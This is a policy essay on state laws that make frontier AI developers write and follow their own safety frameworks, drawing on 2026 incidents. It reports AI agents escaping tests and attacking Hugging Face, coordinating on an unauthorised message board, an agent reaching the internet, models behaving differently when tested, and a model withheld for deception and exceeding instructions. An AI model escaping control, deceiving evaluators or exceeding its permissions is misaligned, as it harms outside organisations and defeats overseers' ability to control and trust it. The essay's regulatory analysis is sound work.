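A dispute over unclear wording in a company's framework arose within weeks of SB 53 taking effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as having "High" cyber capability under its framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the model without the safeguards that the framework required to prevent it from acting against its developers' intentions. Fortune reported that OpenAI disputed this, arguing that the framework required those safeguards only when high cyber capability was combined with an ability to act independently over long periods. OpenAI acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous.

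The allegation does not establish a breach, and only the attorney general, not the Midas Project, can sue for the penalty. The dispute shows a weakness of letting companies write their own rules without review, since both sides could point to the same document and no official had settled its meaning before the release. The public will not learn much from official incident data for some time, because California's first yearly summaries of incident and employee reports are due from January 2027, and the state will anonymise and combine the information.

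In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and other independent researchers scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practices from all the frameworks would score only 52%. Most companies had not set numerical limits on the risk they would tolerate, specified which capabilities would make them pause development, or adopted a systematic way to look for unknown risks.

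These grades depend on the researchers' choice of criteria, and they measure documents rather than conduct. A careful company that writes little down could score badly, while copying a good framework could earn a careless one a high score. But the state laws make the framework the standard for judging the company, so gaps in it matter more than they did when frameworks were voluntary. For example, an attorney general cannot penalise a company for breaking a commitment to pause if its framework doesn't contain one.

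### Federal law and the states

Newsom presented SB 53 as a model for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York and Illinois adopted much of it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging common regulatory model, while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an "emerging patchwork". Both are partly right. A developer could probably use one framework in all three states, because the topics it must cover are almost identical, but it would face different reporting deadlines and need an auditor only for Illinois.

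Federal law could override these state laws. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order could not override those laws by itself; that would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. SB 53 expressly gives way to any federal law that pre-empts it.

All three states also provide for a developer to report incidents under an equivalent federal standard instead of the state's own rules, if the state recognises that standard. Illinois lets a recognised federal standard replace its whole Act, but only if the standard also requires independent audits that are at least as strict as the Act's or substantially equivalent to them.

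## Whether the model suits AI developers

California, New York and Illinois let AI developers write their own safety rules and can penalise them for breaking those rules. Cary Coglianese, who set out the conditions for management-based regulation with David Lazer in 2003, thinks this general approach suits AI. In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), Coglianese and Crum compare a fixed rule to a roadside barrier, which stays in place without anyone holding it. They prefer something like a dog's leash, which lets the animal explore but protects people only while someone holds the other end. The following year, AI models from several developers got out of their tests and into other organisations' computers.

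### The case for management-based rules

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems vary too much and change too fast for fixed rules.
2. Developers know more about their systems than regulators do.
3. Nobody can cheaply measure in advance how much harm a system will do.
4. The law should therefore make developers manage the risks themselves, under outside oversight.

Coglianese and Crum support the first premise with the example of a ban on using racial data. A model could still discriminate by postcode, and the ban might stop its developer from checking for this. Their other examples range from self-driving cars to cancer screening, but only a few companies train the most capable general-purpose models, and they use broadly similar methods. They differ less from one another than fruit juice makers do. The speed of change is a better reason for flexible rules. OpenAI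 planned to release a successor to GPT-6 Astra only a month after the original.

Some fixed rules could outlast several generations of models. For example, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that developers should train frontier models without live internet access. Legislators could make that a prescriptive rule for all developers. Coglianese and Crum accept such rules for well-understood dangers, and suggest that a law might require a chatbot to offer a crisis hotline to someone who asks how to harm themselves. The first premise therefore supports a management duty for hazards nobody has listed yet, but doesn't rule out fixed limits on familiar ones.

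The second premise is true in that developers hold the training data, test results and activity records, but they may not understand what these records show. Unlike a petrol tank, a model may also act differently when it detects a test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions earlier work with OpenAI in which models' awareness of being tested affected their behaviour. Good test results can therefore mislead the developer as well as the regulator.

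On the third premise, Coglianese asked in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, "Exactly how safe is safe enough?" Nobody can answer that by counting catastrophes that haven't happened, but a regulator could measure some of the steps that lead to one. OpenAI has its strongest models try to break out of its test systems, so an inspector could ask how often they succeed and how long staff take to notice. Like leak counts at a chemical plant, these figures would cover one kind of failure and leave out others, such as a user getting help with a weapon.

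Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion still depends on oversight. Coglianese and Crum warn that firms may "go through the motions" unless someone audits them. They cite reductions in toxic pollution and foodborne illness under management-based laws, but neither result concerns rare disasters. They also suggest tighter control where a system has performed badly before, including requiring a regulator to approve the firm's plan.

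### The 2026 incidents as evidence about management

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents had coordinated the attack on an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

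OpenAI's monitoring failed to stop the attack. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed that November, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also alleges that in earlier weeks the company ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping and misusing other organisations' resources. No court has tested these allegations.

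The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* reports that, months before the attack, two employees told executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The newspaper, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, saw the messages and spoke to unnamed employees. OpenAI said that it takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them.

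If this account is right, OpenAI's executives had received the warning, whereas at Buncefield the people who controlled the budget did not understand the problem. A better reporting form would therefore not have helped OpenAI, which needed someone with the authority to delay the tests.

OpenAI's legally required *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk process to models the company has released, but only in some cases to models used internally. This gap mattered in the July attack, which came from experimental models under test. The attorney general sued under unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which do not depend on what a company chose to put in its framework.

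Other developers had similar failures. On 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. The New York Times reports that Google's and Meta's models had also attacked outside systems, and that none of these companies knew at the time. OpenAI's spokesperson, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, complained that the suit singled out one company for a problem that every major developer has found. That is a fair objection to blaming OpenAI alone, but if the problem is that common, a legal duty on all major developers is easier to justify.

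Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that companies often disclosed such incidents weeks or months after they happened, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. In September, OpenAI published a policy on disclosing incidents.

After the July attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on models meant for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes the other changes, including stronger isolation of tests and much wider monitoring. Staff who receive an alert about a likely serious breach now must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A team that followed this rule could have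 cut short an attack lasting two and a half days, provided that the monitoring flagged it.

The new safeguards failed on 20 September, when an agent reached the internet and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI disclosed this within days and paused training of its most capable models. When it reviewed its records, it found earlier unauthorised access that nobody had noticed. Later that month it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests found the model more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions. In that case an internal process worked, and executives accepted the loss of a release.

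These responses show that a developer can stop work when its leaders decide to. But they came during a public scandal, and Coglianese warned in 2023 that a firm's early rigour may fade into routine paperwork.

### Objections to the fit

A chemical engineer can look up the pressure at which a vessel is likely to burst, but an AI auditor has few such figures to check a developer's claims against. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack, said the field lacked good ways to understand or oversee many AI agents working together, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

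Auditors can detect many management failures without a theory of AI. They could plant a false alarm and time the response, or ask what happened to the last ten staff warnings. The lack of such a theory matters more when interpreting a clean audit, because a developer could pass every check while its model was dangerous in a way that nobody yet knew how to test.

Regulators' lack of expertise is a related problem. Brookings' 2023 commentary *The three challenges of AI regulation* quotes Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as saying that no one in government could get AI oversight right. He wanted the companies to set reasonable boundaries themselves. But according to the commentary, governments had already let technology companies make their own rules for online platforms, with poor results for privacy and competition.

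A government could hire more experts, and the small number of developers makes this affordable. If it stationed eight inspectors at each of ten companies, at $500,000 a year per inspector including overheads, the total would be $40 million a year, or 0.2% of the revenue of one developer that earns $20 billion a year. American nuclear plants already have permanent inspectors.

Having few firms also makes regulatory capture easier. Inspectors who spend years in one company may adopt its assumptions or hope to work there, and the companies employ many of the people who could advise the regulator. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. A useful standard needs their engineers' knowledge, but regulators accepted investment banks' view of risk before 2008 largely because they needed the banks' expertise. The SEC had few of these banks to supervise and still assigned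 too few staff to do it.

Competition gives even well-informed executives a reason to hurry. OpenAI's new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power that the monitored activity uses. In Reuters' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*, David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches, says the company's sprint from one launch to the next has left it taking too little care. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. A law could reduce the pressure by imposing the same costs on every developer it covers, but a rival in another country might not face them.

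Responsive regulation also depends on the regulator having several chances to correct a firm. Suppose a regulator starts with persuasion and needs five training runs to reach its toughest penalty. If each run has a 2% chance of causing an irreversible disaster, the chance of one by then is about 10% (1 − 0.98^5). With a firm that spills small amounts of solvent, it would be reasonable to accept five rounds to gain its cooperation.

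The 2026 incidents weaken this objection somewhat, because they gave companies and governments warnings before anything irreversible happened. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". But a more capable model's first failure might be much worse. Regulators could respond to poor records and late reports with persuasion at first, and still require proof of safety before the most dangerous work begins.

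### Licences, liability and fixed limits

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate in 2023 for an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could withdraw the licence. Brookings objects that licences protect established firms, because a newcomer has to satisfy the licensing authority before it can compete. A high threshold would exempt small companies, but not one that was about to become a serious rival. Licensing is compatible with management-based regulation. British oil platforms, for example, need an accepted safety case to operate, and the operator still writes the safety case.

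Liability lets a firm choose its own precautions and makes it pay for any harm it causes. This works badly when the harm could exceed everything the firm owns. If a training run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected loss to society is $10 billion. A company worth $1 trillion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is $1 billion. It would have too little reason to spend $2 billion on a safeguard that removed the risk.

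Others want stricter limits on development. Florida's attorney general asked a court in September 2026 to halt ChatGPT's development until it had guardrails approved by a third party. Robinson wants safeguards closer to those in nuclear power and aviation. Both industries combine management systems with fixed technical requirements, so his proposal may be compatible with the approach Coglianese and Crum favour.

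Mandates could also come too early and lock in methods that soon prove wrong. OpenAI says there are no standards yet for embedding outside evaluators in a company, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. The lack of standards is a good reason not to prescribe one test for every model, but a weaker reason not to require developers to keep records, report incidents and admit investigators, since those duties would help people work out what the standards should be.

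### Four proposed designs

Each of the following proposals responds to a failure that regulators or investigators have already seen elsewhere.

| Design | Earlier failure it addresses | OpenAI's arrangements in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before training or release | Transport Canada did not approve MMA's plan for one-person trains or check its promised precautions | Its own leaders approve each stage |
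| Safety case with a written dissent | The authors of the Nimrod's safety case assumed that the aircraft was safe | A member of another team writes the dissent |
| Embedded outside evaluators | OSHA made only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City before the 2005 accident | Four organisations have agreed to assessments |
| Safety officer who must report being overruled | BP's safety experts had little power before Deepwater Horizon | Some senior leaders can veto a training run |

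A regulator that reviewed models only before release would have been too late to prevent the Hugging Face attack, which happened during testing. But a two-month review that hardly matters for an oil platform built to last decades would be a long delay for a model that its developer may replace within months. A legislator could require approval of a developer's plan only for training and tests in which a highly capable model can run code or use outside tools. The regulator would still need enough expertise to refuse a bad plan, or its approval would only make the plan look better.

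*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) applies the idea to training. The company says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning. It treats full safety cases as a long-term goal, because new capabilities make it hard to match the rigor of those used in aviation or nuclear power.

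卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes the plan more fully. Someone outside the team that wrote the safety case looks for flaws in it and separately estimates the risk, and the training team has to respond. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto the run. If staff discover a new weakness that undermines the safety case, they must start a process for pausing every affected run.

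The dissent partly addresses Nancy Leveson's complaint that safety cases tend to be one-sided. But the dissenter works for the same company and may want the same launch to succeed. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises the plan but worries that it relies on listing risks. He also wants OpenAI to count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even when a safeguard stops it, much as a chemical plant should investigate near misses.

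Engineers from other industries can help to judge safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties each safety case to a specific context. A case for a model sealed off from the internet therefore provides little evidence about the safety of the same model with access to a customer's files, and the developer would need to make the argument again for that use.

**Embedded outside evaluators.** In September 2026 Altman promised outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other groups. Apollo Research will send six people for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment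 Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers.

This is a large improvement on the Hugging Face investigation, for which three people had six days on site. If each worked eight hours a day, they had 144 hours in total, compared with about 1,000 for one of OSHA's refinery inspections. The three had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

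The evaluators still have much less access than an employee. They cannot read staff messages on Slack, and OpenAI decides which employees Apollo may approach freely. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how any redactions limit its conclusions. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

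Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* points out that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. The evaluators may learn a great deal about a model without finding out that a manager skipped a required review. Illinois's yearly compliance audits would cover whether OpenAI keeps those commitments from 2028. The Gujarat experiment suggests also having an independent body assign the evaluators and pay them from a common fund.

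OpenAI gives three senior staff a veto, which is more power than the two employees who emailed executives had. But the vetoes don't require anyone to tell a regulator when a leader ignores a warning, and all three veto holders depend on the company for their jobs. Braithwaite's model would have required the head of an internal safety unit to tell a regulator how the executives had answered those emails. The regulator could then have asked for the monitoring plan before the tests continued.

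Executives might respond by consulting the officer less often, so the law would need to require the officer's written opinion before every major training run. It would also need to protect the officer. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told OpenAI's oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their own recent dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Jasmine Wang had helped lead the safety case programme, and Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation.

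OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers for breaking rules on sensitive information and had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Where a safety officer has a legal duty to report, a legislator could require an outside body to review the company's reasons before a dismissal took effect.
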